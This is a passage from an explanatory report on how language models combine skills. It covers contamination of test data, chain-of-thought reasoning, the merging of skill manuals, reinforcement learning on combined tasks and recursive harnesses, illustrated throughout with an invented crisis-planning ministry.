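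Step-by-step models also sometimes gave the right final answer after writing wrong intermediate results. This happened with the original operations, where different sequences of steps can lead to the same output, but not with the substitution tables. A ministry should therefore check the intermediate figures in a plan, such as patients per day and litres of diesel per hospital, even when the conclusion looks sensible.

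The percentages would not carry over to a crisis. Most of the models had only three layers, though a version with 12 layers showed similar trends. The tasks run in one direction, whereas an epidemic and a power failure affect each other continually. An answer with one wrong letter scored zero, so a direct model may have been closer to the truth than its score suggests. In a crisis, a forecast of 9,000 cases is still useful if the true number is 9,500. But the equivalence problem comes from the choice of test cases, so it can distort a test of any model.

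### The same problem in real training data

Pruthi and colleagues looked for the effect in a larger model, Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. They used LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, and had the model predict a program's output. They chose nine functions, each with six programs that computed it in different ways. They trained the model further on four of the six programs for none, five or all nine functions, and tested it on programs they had left out.

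Accuracy rose substantially when training included other programs for the same function, and only slightly when it did not. Replacing the functions' names with random strings did not change this pattern, so the model was not just recognising names. Accuracy on a few functions improved without any equivalent program in training, possibly because other programs in the data were similar. The researchers could not control every difference between the programs, and they do not claim that equivalence explains the whole gain.

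Real training data also commonly contain equivalents of test questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for *semantic duplicates*, which are worded differently from a test question but teach a model how to solve it. They found at least one for 76 percent of the problems in CodeForces, a programming test, and for every problem in another, MBPP. Developers filter test questions out of training data, but none of the standard filters removed more than 6.5 percent of these duplicates.

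The researchers trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and also on the half without duplicates. It stayed about the same on a related test, which suggests that the model had learned the style of MuSR rather than reasoning in general. However, that comparison is weak because Olmo 3 was barely better than guessing on the related test before this training.

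### Two crises that are new in different ways

Suppose volcanic ash has shut down a city's power stations, a cyberattack has closed its fuel terminal, and a parasite unknown to science is making people ill. No record contains this combination of conditions. But the parasite spreads through dirty water and chlorine kills it, so the crisis behaves much like the cholera outbreak in Khartoum. A model that repeated a cholera plan, with generators for the waterworks and chlorine for households, would do well.

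Suppose an earthquake strikes a city where a respiratory virus is already widespread. In every earlier case the model has read about, the earthquake came first and disease broke out weeks later. Relief agencies gathered survivors in a few large camps, where food and doctors could reach them quickly, and dealt with infections as they appeared. Only the order has changed, as with filter and mode, but now the camps will spread the virus. A model that can combine what it knows about shelter and infection would suggest many small shelters, or testing people on arrival.

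When a test mixes the two kinds of crisis, the score depends on the proportion of each. A model that gets 80 percent of the first kind right and none of the second scores 64 percent if 80 of 100 test scenarios are of the first kind, but 16 percent if only 20 are. Most tests, like SCAN, count a combination as new if its particular set of parts never appeared together in training, so a tester who invents scenarios by listing unusual conditions doesn't know what proportion of them are of each kind.

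The tester can sort the scenarios beforehand. For each one, specialists pick the most similar past crisis and judge whether the plan for that crisis would work, even in part, without changes. If it would, the tester should group the scenario with those that behave like an old crisis, for the same reason that a low threshold gave the more trustworthy score for direct models. The tester should then report a separate score for each group.

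A good score on the first kind is still useful, because it shows that the model can recognise an old problem under a new description. If a crisis turns out to be an old problem of this sort, direct coverage in the training data may be all that a ministry needs. But the ministry can't count on facing a crisis like that, and a plan copied from the wrong precedent may look just as competent as a sound one.

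### Why written steps help

The gap between direct and step-by-step models also appears when models combine facts. *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (Yao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained with and without written reasoning, known as *chain of thought* or CoT. The models learned single facts, such as which country someone was born in and what that country's capital is, and then had to combine two of them.

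About 5 percent of the facts appeared in training but never as part of a combination. Models trained to answer immediately could not combine these facts even after millions of training steps. Models trained to write down the intermediate answer, in this example the country, learned to combine them almost perfectly.

Yao and colleagues examined the models' internal processing to find out why. A transformer, the standard design for language models, passes its input through a stack of layers each time it produces a word. To answer a two-part question without written steps, it has to find the country in the lower layers and look up the capital in the remaining ones. In an eight-layer model working this way, the country emerged only at the fifth layer, and only for the kinds of combination the model had practised. If a model writes the country down, the country becomes part of the input to the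 whole stack. Finding the capital is then a single-fact question, which the model has already learned to answer. With written steps, even a two-layer model could learn to answer the two-part questions.

The method tolerates some mistakes in the training examples. When the researchers put errors only in the second step, the models were largely unaffected as long as fewer than a fifth of the examples were wrong. Errors in both steps did much more damage, even when only 5 or 10 percent of the examples had them. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that simple skills are harder to define in real problems than in their invented facts.

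Larger models can sometimes answer correctly without writing out steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* describes a test with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Answering immediately, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60 percent of two-step questions right and 34 percent of three-step ones. It did not score zero as the small models did when answering directly, but its accuracy still fell sharply with one more step.

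Those questions used facts the models already knew, whereas many important facts in a crisis are new. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models, including GPT-4o, could not combine two newly taught facts without writing out their reasoning, but could sometimes combine a new fact with a familiar one. Supplying the facts in the question may not be enough either. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with eight billion parameters were given the birth years of three people and told that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. When asked for the birth year of someone in the second group, no model reliably beat the 33 percent expected from guessing.

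A ministry can therefore improve its chances of getting a good answer by asking the model for each step. Before asking which hospital should get the last diesel, it can ask how many patients at each hospital are on oxygen, then how much power their equipment needs, then how much diesel that would take. But the ministry has to know which steps matter. If nobody asks how the virus affects the crews who deliver the diesel, the model may leave that step out.

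### Separate manuals in an emergency

A ministry short of time might give a model its existing manuals on epidemics, fuel and relief centres, and leave it to combine them. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a small version of this. The *prompt* (the text a model receives with a request) contained examples of two simple skills and a few examples of the two combined.

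In one task, an asterisk means "replace each word with its opposite" and a hash sign means "swap the two words". An example with an asterisk turns "dry lie" into "wet stand", and one with a hash sign turns "sad less" into "less sad". With both symbols, "rich humble" should become "proud poor". The researchers tested 12 openly available models on nine such combinations.

More examples of the combined task helped, but more examples of the simple skills usually hurt. When the number of examples of each skill rose from 2 to 30, the average accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model dropped by 7.5 percent. The models often performed only one of the two operations, and they were more likely to perform an operation alone when they had been given more examples of it. They seemed to match the question to the most similar example instead of combining two.

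Showing the intermediate result in the combined examples did not stop the simple examples from hurting performance. In one case, a model correctly replaced both words with their opposites, then performed both operations again when it should only have swapped the words. Labeling every example with the step it belonged to and marking the missing steps with question marks helped more, raising the accuracy of Mistral's 8x7B model from 71.2 to 87.5 percent. For the newer Llama 3.3, showing the intermediate results was enough to raise accuracy from 77.2 to 92.2 percent. Liu and colleagues did not test the most powerful models of the time, such as GPT-5.

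Other researchers have tested models with written instructions for real work rather than word puzzles. Developers call these instruction files *skills*. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 combinations of model and software on 87 practical tasks, with and without manuals prepared by people. The manuals raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent, and short, focused sets did better than exhaustive ones. When models wrote their own manuals first, they did worse than with none. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that even with the manuals prepared by people, results got worse on 13 of the 87 tasks.

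Models are most likely to miss rules when two manuals apply to the same job. For *One Skill Takes Over*, Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad (2026) wrote pairs of manuals for jobs such as reporting a software bug, with six rules in each manual. Seven models followed 93 to 99 percent of a manual's rules when given only that manual, but 61 to 62 percent when also given a second manual for the same job. Adding a manual for a different job did not lower the percentage.

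Direct contradictions explain little of this loss, since each pair of manuals had only one. In 45 to 78 percent of answers, the model followed every rule found only in one manual and none of those found only in the other, although these rules were compatible. This happened mostly because the models imitated the worked example in each manual. Telling a model which manual had priority did not make it follow the missing rules. Telling models to apply both manuals helped the two strongest, but only about a fifth of their answers were completely correct.

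In the invented case, the manuals on epidemics and fuel mostly cover different jobs, but the manuals on epidemics and relief centres both apply to the layout of a centre. If the relief manual includes a worked example with one large hall, a model may copy that layout and fail to apply the epidemic manual's limit on crowding.

Razmara and colleagues remedied this by having Claude Opus 5.5 merge the two manuals into one, which ended with an example that obeyed both sets of rules. With the merged manual, all seven models followed 96 to 99 percent of the rules that could be satisfied together. Such an example helps only if it is correct, but in an unprecedented crisis nobody has yet seen a correct response. An epidemiologist and a relief planner could still work out one small example together, such as the layout of a single centre, before the ministry asks for a national plan.

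The ministry can also use the manuals one at a time. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), researchers taught models skills separately, such as changing the name or the total in a record. Average accuracy was at most 7.6 percent when the models had to use two skills at once, but 88 to 100 percent when they used one skill, wrote down the result and used the other in a second request. These skills were strings of numbers learned in training, which may interfere with each other more than written instructions do. The largest model tested could usually apply two written instructions at once if they changed different parts of the record, but the instructions still interfered in all six pairs where the order of the changes mattered.

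Order matters for the relief centres too. The ministry could first give the model the epidemic manual and ask how many people may safely share a hall. It could then start a new request with the relief manual and that number, and ask where to put the centres. If there are too few halls, the ministry has to take the model's answer back to the first step, because moving people to unheated buildings would change their risk of falling ill.

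## Training on single skills compared with training on combinations

A ministry can work around a model's difficulty in combining skills by asking for one step at a time. Developers would rather fix the difficulty through training, but researchers disagree about what training is needed. Some experiments suggest that a model can practise each skill alone and then learn to combine them with little help, while others suggest that training has to include combined examples from early on.

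### Rewards for correct answers

Developers now train many models by *reinforcement learning* on problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and the program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. In a common version, the weight of each attempt is

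(its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Unlike *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions, reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to show the model how to reach the answer. Sceptics argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model more consistent at things it could already do occasionally. If they are right, reinforcement learning can't teach a model to combine skills it has never combined.

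### Experiments that disagree

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels. The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so a model could not guess what they did. The researchers first taught Llama 3.1, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, each function separately. They then divided the functions into two groups, trained the model on one group with reinforcement learning, and tested it on combinations from the other.

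Rewarding the model for single functions brought its accuracy on them to about 90 percent, but its accuracy stayed below 25 percent on pairs and near zero on longer chains. Rewarding it for pairs raised its accuracy from 5 to about 30 percent on chains of three, and from 1 to 15 percent on chains of four. A copy of the model fine-tuned on its own correct solutions to the same pairs reached only 15 percent on pairs and never passed 2.6 percent on chains of three.

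Rewarding the model for pairs also changed its mistakes. Models trained without those rewards mostly ignored part of the chain or misread its order. The model trained with them stopped ignoring functions, and its most common mistake was carrying one out incorrectly.

Yuan and colleagues also report evidence against the sceptics' view that training only makes a model more consistent. On chains of five, the trained model's lead over an untrained copy grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. If training had only improved consistency, the untrained copy should have caught up when given enough attempts.

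Their most encouraging result for the proposal comes from a second task, Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers using the four operations of arithmetic to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 17 percent of three-number puzzles. After practising combinations of string functions, it solved 35 percent, although it had received no rewards for Countdown. A model that had practised the string combinations without learning the basics of Countdown failed completely. So some skill at combining carried over to a new subject, but only where the model already knew the parts.

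*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) reports a different result with a small Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters. The problems used arithmetic on 11 symbols, with totals that wrap around as hours do on a clock. Some problems asked for the result of a series of steps, and others for an unknown starting value. In a combined problem, the answer to one part became a number in the next. The researchers fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts. Accuracy rose substantially if the worked solutions had included two-part problems, but not at all if they hadn't, even though the model had the separate skills.

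Krishnamurthy and colleagues say their result is in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues. One possible explanation is that the models had different success rates at the start, since a model learns nothing from a problem until at least one attempt is right. Yuan and colleagues gave their model 16 attempts at each problem. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time will get at least one right answer on 56 percent of problems. At a 1 percent success rate, this falls to 15 percent of problems, and at 0.1 percent to fewer than 2 percent. Yuan and colleagues rewarded pairs, the easiest combinations, and Llama had surely read nested functions in ordinary computer code. Krishnamurthy and colleagues went straight to longer chains, where a small model that had seen no combined examples may hardly ever have earned a reward.

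Other experiments fit this explanation. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, had models write programs from 119 operations on coloured grids, and counted a problem as solved if any of 64 attempts worked. Models trained only on single operations scored 0 percent on combinations, and reinforcement learning did not raise the score. Fine-tuning on 250 examples of two combined operations raised it to 33.6 percent. The results in Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, support Yuan and colleagues more. Their model learned to solve problems that it had rarely solved before, even when given many more attempts. But its earlier training had consisted of chains of symbol replacements, so it had already been trained on sequences of steps.

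Reinforcement learning can extend a small ability to combine skills, but the evidence that it can create one from nothing is weak. In *OMEGA* (2025), rewarding models for using two mathematical skills separately seldom helped them solve problems that needed both. A large language model has been trained on many texts that combine arithmetic and logistics, so it already has some ability to combine those. It may have very little when a problem involves both oxygen supply and ceasefire talks.

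### Longer problems and new shapes

A chain of four functions is longer than a pair but arranged the same way, with each step feeding the next. A crisis may also require an arrangement of steps that the model has not practised. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used Countdown to test length and arrangement separately.

Qwen models were trained on puzzles with three or four numbers. Given 32 attempts at each puzzle, the smallest model found a correct answer to 68 percent of five-number puzzles and 41 percent of six-number ones. For the test of arrangement, the training set excluded every puzzle with the pattern A/B + C and all the four-number patterns built on it. The model still learned to use these patterns. It could write such expressions before training, but rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them.

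Some arrangements were much harder than others. Suppose the numbers are 1, 3, 4 and 6 and the target is 24. One solution is 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4). A model writing from left to right has to write "6 ÷" before the difficult part. The smallest model was right 61 percent of the time when it used division this way, with three numbers after the sign. It was right 77 percent of the time with three numbers before the sign, and 88 percent with two on each side. A model with seven billion parameters had smaller gaps, scoring 80, 83 and 91 percent.

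A crisis plan is awkwardly arranged if it names the port that the envoys should demand before working out how much fuel the hospitals need. The ministry can avoid this by asking for the fuel figures first and the recommendation last.

### Chains, switches and merges

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, made the most direct comparison of the two kinds of training. They describe a task as a *dependency graph*, in which each point is one use of a skill and an arrow from one point to another means that the second use needs the result of the first. The graphs have three levels of difficulty:

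- **Single-skill chain:** the model applies the same skill repeatedly, and each result feeds the next step.
- **Multi-skill chain:** the steps still form one line, but the model has to switch between skills.
- **Branch-merge graph:** the work divides into separate lines, and the model later has to bring their results together.

For the chains, the researchers used five standard ways of storing data, the simplest of which is a list. A single-skill exercise might give the model the list [1, 2, 3] and ask it to insert 4 at position 2, counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined exercise might then ask it to delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. A mistake at any step is likely to make the final answer wrong.

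For the merges, the model had to split a row of numbers into halves, keep splitting until single numbers remained, then combine summaries of the pieces. Each summary included the largest total of any run of neighbouring numbers in that piece. In the row −4, 3, 2, −5, the best run in the left half totals 3 and the best in the right half totals 2, but the best in the whole row crosses the middle and totals 3 + 2 = 5. A model that compared only the best run from each half would answer 3. To get 5, it must also add the best total for a run ending at the left half's last number to the best total for a run starting at the right half's first number.

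The main model was a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one copy on single-skill exercises and another on exercises that combined skills, for the same number of steps. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and test problems went up to length 30. Length means the size of the starting data and, in the combined exercises, also the number of operations.

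Both kinds of training helped on single-skill chains. Single-skill training brought only a small gain on the combined tasks and little or none on multi-skill chains, which became harder the more often they switched between inserting and deleting. OLMo 3 (seven billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (eight billion) showed the same pattern on these chains. Combined training clearly improved performance on the combined tasks and did about as well as single-skill training on the single skills.

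The gap between single-skill and combined training was widest where branches had to merge. Every copy of the model performed the separate skills almost perfectly, but the copy trained on single skills soon fell to near zero on the combined task as the problems grew. The copy trained on combinations did much better, though it also got sharply worse on longer problems.

A combined exercise contains many operations, so the combined training may have provided more practice per problem. The extra practice could explain part of the gap on the chains, but it can't easily explain the merging result, because the models had already almost mastered the separate skills there.

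Combined training carried over well to differently shaped data, but only modestly to tasks that needed a new skill or described the problem in everyday language, for example as patients booking clinic appointments. In a small trial with more practical tasks, models had to turn a user's request into commands for other software. Training on requests that needed one command did not carry over well to requests that needed several, while training on requests that needed several worked well for both kinds.

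### How small errors become large failures

He and colleagues explain the gap partly by errors that build up over a task and partly by intermediate states that single-skill training seldom contains. They proved that

chance of failing the combined task ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the average error rate on the single-skill exercises, and C measures how poorly those exercises cover the states that arise during the combined task. Each state has a ratio, which is the number of times it is expected to arise in a run without mistakes divided by its share of the exercises, and C is the largest of these ratios.

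For a task of T steps, C is at least T, and it equals T only if the exercises contain each state in the same proportion as the task does. In that case, a 30-step task with an error rate of 0.5 percent fails at most 15 percent of the time. But if a state that arises in every run makes up only one in 1,000 exercises, C is at least 1,000. The limit on failure is then at least 500 percent, and a limit above 100 percent provides no guarantee.

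A high score on single skills can be misleading. In an extreme case, a model might append the numbers 1 to 20 to a list, one at a time, and always get the last one wrong. It would score 95 percent on the separate steps but fail the whole task every time. If errors occurred independently at the same rate, some runs would succeed, but here every run includes the step the model gets wrong.

Merging creates states that never occur in single-skill exercises, where there is always exactly one thing to do next. When two branches are open, the model has to choose which one to continue, and later retrieve a result that it may have written much earlier. A perfect score on the exercises doesn't guarantee that the model can handle these states.

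Generalizing from combined tasks to single skills is easier than the reverse. If a wrong first step always ruins the final answer, a model that completes 90 percent of combined tasks must get at least 90 percent of their first steps right. It will do as well on separate exercises that resemble those steps.

The proof bounds the worst case, so it doesn't establish that these causes produced the experimental results, but the effect of switching skills is consistent with the proof. A list that has just lost an item may be a slightly unusual starting point for an insertion, the way a hospital that has just lost power is an unusual starting point for a staffing plan.

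### A decision with medical, transport and political inputs

Choosing a port in the invented case is a merge. Suppose the doctors report that the hospitals have ten days of diesel left and will then need 100,000 litres a day. The transport planners estimate that the eastern port could supply 300,000 litres a day and the western port 120,000. The envoys expect to need 21 days to open the eastern port and eight for the western one.

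None of the three specialists could work out what to do from their own figures alone. A transport planner would choose the eastern port, but the hospitals would then go 11 days without fuel. The western port opens in time and covers their needs, so the envoys should press for that one first. If the epidemic doubles the hospitals' demand to 200,000 litres, the western port is no longer enough, and the ministry must also ration power or find fuel elsewhere until the eastern port opens.

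A model could estimate all these numbers correctly and still recommend the eastern port, perhaps because the transport analysis was the longest or the most recent. A tester can check for this by asking the questions separately and then together. If the model gets each of three independent estimates right 90 percent of the time, it should get all three right about 73 percent of the time. If it makes the right choice in only 40 percent of cases, something other than the estimates is probably going wrong.

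The tester can then show the model the correct estimates side by side and ask it to choose again. If it now chooses well, it had trouble keeping track of the results, and the ministry can fix this by collecting them in a table before asking for a decision. If it still chooses badly, it can't weigh the estimates against one another, and a person should make the choice.

### Joining problems that already exist

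Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, made combined training examples by linking ordinary mathematics problems. Their first motive was to avoid wasting problems that had become too easy. Once a model gets a problem right on every attempt, it learns nothing more from it. This happens to more problems as the model improves, and in one run it happened to about three quarters of 12,000.

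One of their problems asks for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3. The values are 2 and 5, so the answer is 7, which the researchers call X. They take a second problem that contains the number 1, replace the 1 with Y, and add the sentence "Y is 6 less than X." The model now has to solve the first problem to solve the second. The second problem's answer stays the same, so the checking program needs no changes.

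The researchers trained Qwen3 models of four sizes on single problems or on linked pairs, and then tested them on chains of three.

| Parameters | Accuracy on chains of three after training on single problems | After training on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The 14-billion-parameter model did well even without training on pairs of skills, which suggests that stronger models may need less training on combinations. The largest model is an exception, but it uses only some of its parameters for each word.

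The benefit of training on linked problems apparently came from having to find X and then use it. With equal numbers of training problems, the smallest model averaged 28.1 percent on six standard tests after training on single problems and 30.3 percent after training on linked pairs. It averaged 24.8 percent after training on the same pairs placed side by side without a link, and 28.0 percent after training on linked pairs that gave the value of X.

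Linking problems across subjects helped too. Training on physics problems linked to mathematics problems gave an average of 32.6 percent, compared with 29.5 percent for training on mathematics first and physics afterwards, and 26.8 percent for a simple mixture. A developer could link an epidemiology problem to a fuel problem by making the number of patients in the first determine the demand for diesel in the second.

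Training only on chains of three gave 29.8 percent, slightly less than training only on pairs. Training on single problems, then pairs, then chains of three gave 36.4 percent, though this also involved more training.

Each of these links runs in one direction and passes along a single number. They are chains in the classification of He and colleagues, so training on them gives no practice in merging or handling feedback.

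### Choosing which combinations to add

A set of 12,000 problems can form almost 144 million ordered pairs, so a developer has to choose which ones to use. In *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) observe that single skills are plentiful in training data but most complex combinations are rare. They label each existing example with the skills it needs, record which skills occur together, and use these records to build a tree with closely related skills on neighbouring branches. A program then picks skills that are as far apart in the tree as possible but still make sense together, and a language model writes an example that needs all of them.

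A Llama 3 model trained on 4,000 such examples scored 23.0 on WildBench, a test of complex requests on which scores can be negative. It scored −6.1 after training on 52,000 simpler examples and 19.7 after training on 4,000 that paired skills at random. The gaps between −6.1 and the other two scores are hard to interpret because the simpler examples were also made differently. The comparison with random pairing is fairer, and it suggests that having combinations at all matters more than choosing them cleverly. In another experiment, adding 500 two-skill examples to 4,000 single-skill ones raised the score from −22.75 to 23.91.

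This method avoids absurd combinations of skills by looking for ones close to those that already occur, but an unprecedented crisis may require skills that almost never occur together. A developer preparing for crises would have to search deliberately for more distant combinations. One way to start would be to count which conditions have occurred together in the past and look for combinations that are missing, such as closed ports with failing power.

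It also seems better to cover many combinations thinly than a few thoroughly. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained image generators from scratch on simple drawings. They varied the share of combinations, such as colour with shape, that appeared in training and the number of pictures of each. Models that saw many combinations a few times each did better on new combinations than models that saw a few combinations many times. Uselis and colleagues had found something similar in image-recognition models.

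Variety within the training range did little to help with cases outside it. Sethi and colleagues trained a model to draw circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels. It drew intermediate sizes correctly 97 percent of the time but failed at 27 pixels and above. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 pictures made no clear difference. These are small models drawing simple shapes, but the same limit may apply to the severity of a crisis. A model trained on blackouts of up to a week may be prepared for new combinations of short blackouts but not for a blackout that lasts a month.

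### What invented crises can and cannot add

Invented scenarios could provide the kinds of practice that linked mathematics problems don't. A developer could build a simulator in which ports, hospitals and an epidemic affect one another, generate thousands of versions of the port decision, and reward the model when the hospitals stay supplied. Each version would require a merge, and the simulator would check the result.

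The scenarios have to require the merge. If the eastern port both opens sooner and supplies more fuel, a model can choose it without looking at the hospitals. Ma and Anand found that examples with shortcuts like this are almost useless. For example, flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it half a turn, so it teaches nothing about combining operations. An eight-billion-parameter model solved 0.6 percent of new problems after training on combinations that a single operation could replace, and 18.3 percent after training on combinations that no single operation could replace, with examples chosen to rule out simpler explanations.

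Examples with shortcuts also made the good examples less useful. The score fell from 14.7 to 3.6 percent as the share of examples with shortcuts rose from 16 to 77 percent, with the total fixed at 100 examples. Scenario writers can screen out shortcuts by asking each specialist to solve a scenario alone and discarding the scenario if any of them succeeds.

A more serious weakness is that a scenario contains only the interactions its writers thought of. If they assume that the effects of closed ports and failing power simply add up, the scenario will reward forecasts that are too low whenever each problem makes the other worse.

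Training on a scenario that omits how two crises interact can be worse than no training. Suppose a simulator has 100 fuel drivers and an epidemic that infects patients but never drivers. Putting all 100 on the road and housing them together will deliver more fuel than keeping 20 apart in reserve, so reinforcement learning will reinforce the first plan thousands of times. In a real epidemic, the drivers would infect one another, and the hospitals would need the reserve to keep running. A model without this training might have kept a reserve out of ordinary caution.

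Developers could reduce the problem by varying the rules from task to task, as Lake and Baroni did with the meanings of words. A crisis simulator could vary which conditions affect each other, and how strongly, and give the model a few days of reports to work this out. Twelve conditions allow 132 such effects, counting each direction separately, and the simulator could include even those its designers consider unlikely. Training would then reward the model for checking how the conditions interact before committing to a plan. But varying these effects can't prepare the model for interactions with conditions the simulator leaves out, such as the drivers' health.

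It would also help to have several teams write scenarios independently and to keep one team's work out of training. A model that does well on new scenarios from the other teams but badly on the held-out team's scenarios has probably learned the habits of particular authors. A good score on the held-out scenarios is more reassuring, although that team may have overlooked the same interactions as everyone else. Only real crises contain interactions that no author chose, so a developer with records of recent crises should save some for testing.

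## How current AI systems handle problems without precedent

Most experiments on combining skills used small models and artificial tasks. AI systems of 2026 provide stronger evidence that combining skills can substitute for training data on unprecedented crises. Some can handle tasks much longer than any they trained on, and others have proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

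### Splitting an unfamiliar task into familiar calls

A *harness* is the software around a language model that controls what goes into each call to the model and what happens to the output. In a common design, the model works in turns, and each call includes the full record of earlier turns. As the record grows, it looks less like anything in the training data, and the model's answers get worse, even if it could solve each piece of the task separately.

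*Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies a harness called a Recursive Language Model, which keeps the task's documents in a file outside the model. A *root call* sees the request and short excerpts from the file, then writes a program that cuts the documents into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh call with a simple question, and combines the answers. Each call therefore gets an input the model can handle, although the task as a whole is new to the model.

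Suppose the health ministry in the invented case has 2,000 hospital reports and wants to know how long each region's oxygen will last. The root call could have a separate call read each report and return the hospital's stock and daily use, so no call would have to read more than one report. Ordinary code would then total both figures for each region and divide stock by daily use.

### Longer tasks and new subjects

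The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on six kinds of short task, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. In one task, the model gets a long list of questions and has to work out a property of the whole list, such as the most common type of question. Without a harness, the model often scored higher in training but struggled with longer versions. With a recursive harness, which let it hand parts of a task to other model calls, it learned more slowly, but its scores on long tasks closely followed its scores on short ones. In the list task, it had learned to divide the list and have other calls label the pieces, so a longer list only required more calls.

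The 64-fold increase is less impressive than it sounds because the task was to find particular items in a long text, which the model could do by writing ordinary search code. A simpler harness that also let the model write code did well on the same task. On tasks where the model had to judge the meaning of each piece of text, the increase was at most 16-fold.

The learned method also carried over to new subjects. A model trained on lists of questions did better on lists of spam messages, and one trained to find texts in a similar writing style did better at finding similar mathematics problems. In each case the two tasks shared a structure, such as searching a collection and ranking the results. Similarly, a model that had learned to go through stock reports warehouse by warehouse might be able to do the same with a new epidemic's records, hospital by hospital.

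### Finding the split

Zhang and colleagues then used eight harder tests that did not share a structure with the short tasks. This table gives the average scores.

| Set-up | Qwen3.8 (27 billion parameters) | Qwen3 (30 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| No harness | 30.5 | 22.6 |
| Recursive harness, no extra training | 46.1 | 15.3 |
| Harness, with rewards on the short tasks | 48.5 | 22.3 |
| Harness, with rewards on invented tasks that need the right split | 52.9 | 25.0 |
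| Harness, with worked examples of the right split | 58.5 | – |

The harness alone helped the newer model a lot but made the older one worse. Training the newer model on the short tasks added only 2.4 points. Worked examples produced the largest gain, 12.4 points (26.9 percent), but somebody else had to find the split for them.

For each test, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, examples of the same kind of task and records of earlier attempts. It proposed a program for dividing the work, then invented tasks with different content that the same program would solve. Nobody can give a model examples of a crisis that has not happened. A strong model might find a good split from the ministry's request alone, but the 26.9 percent gain is not evidence that it would.

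Telling a model how to divide the work may not be enough. In one experiment, researchers joined tasks into sets of four, in which solving one task unlocked the next. They chose tasks that the trained model solved 97.5 percent of the time, so it should have completed about 90 percent of the sets if its errors were independent, but it completed 55.2 percent. When they suggested that it solve one task and hand the rest to a fresh copy of itself, the figure dropped to 47.2 percent. It rose to 77.5 percent only after they trained the model on examples of handing tasks over.

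### What no single call sees

Splitting a task works best when the pieces are nearly independent, as in Simon's near-decomposable systems. Otherwise, one piece may contain a fact that matters to another. Suppose a system uses one model call to count patients on oxygen from the hospital reports, and another to find out from the harbour reports how many pilots know the safe route through the mines to the western port. The second call returns eight, but six of those pilots are in hospital with the virus. The hospital reports list patients' occupations, but the system used the first call only to count patients on oxygen. Both calls return correct answers, yet the plan relies on a port that can receive hardly any ships.

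The harness could have a call compare every pair of reports, but 2,000 reports make almost two million pairs and more than 1.3 billion triples. A precaution that takes far fewer calls is to tell each call to return anything unusual along with its answer, then use one final call to check all the summaries for findings that affect each other. This helps only if the call that processes the hospital reports flags six harbour pilots in one ward as unusual.

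### From OMEGA to the proofs of 2026

Mathematics offers a much harder test of whether models can go beyond their training data. In June 2025 the results were discouraging. The seven-billion-parameter model in *OMEGA*, for instance, was trained to find the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and the roots of polynomials, but did not improve on problems that needed both skills. One such problem is to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4, which is x² + 1. Performance improved little for most other pairs of skills, but rose by 7.5 and 15 percentage points for two pairs of closely related skills.

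The model almost never found a new strategy. One problem was to count the n-letter words that can be spelled with a, b and c if no letter may appear n times. In training, the model had learned to count such words case by case. It is quicker to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that use only one letter. On problems that required a similar change of method, accuracy often stayed at zero. The only notable gain, of 10 points, came from easy versions that the old method could still solve. On one type of problem, training on the old method lowered accuracy by 30 points.

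OMEGA's training experiments used small models, which the best systems have since far surpassed. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains that the conjecture concerns a problem of satisfying many constraints at once. Roughly, it states that even a poor approximate solution can be extremely hard to find.

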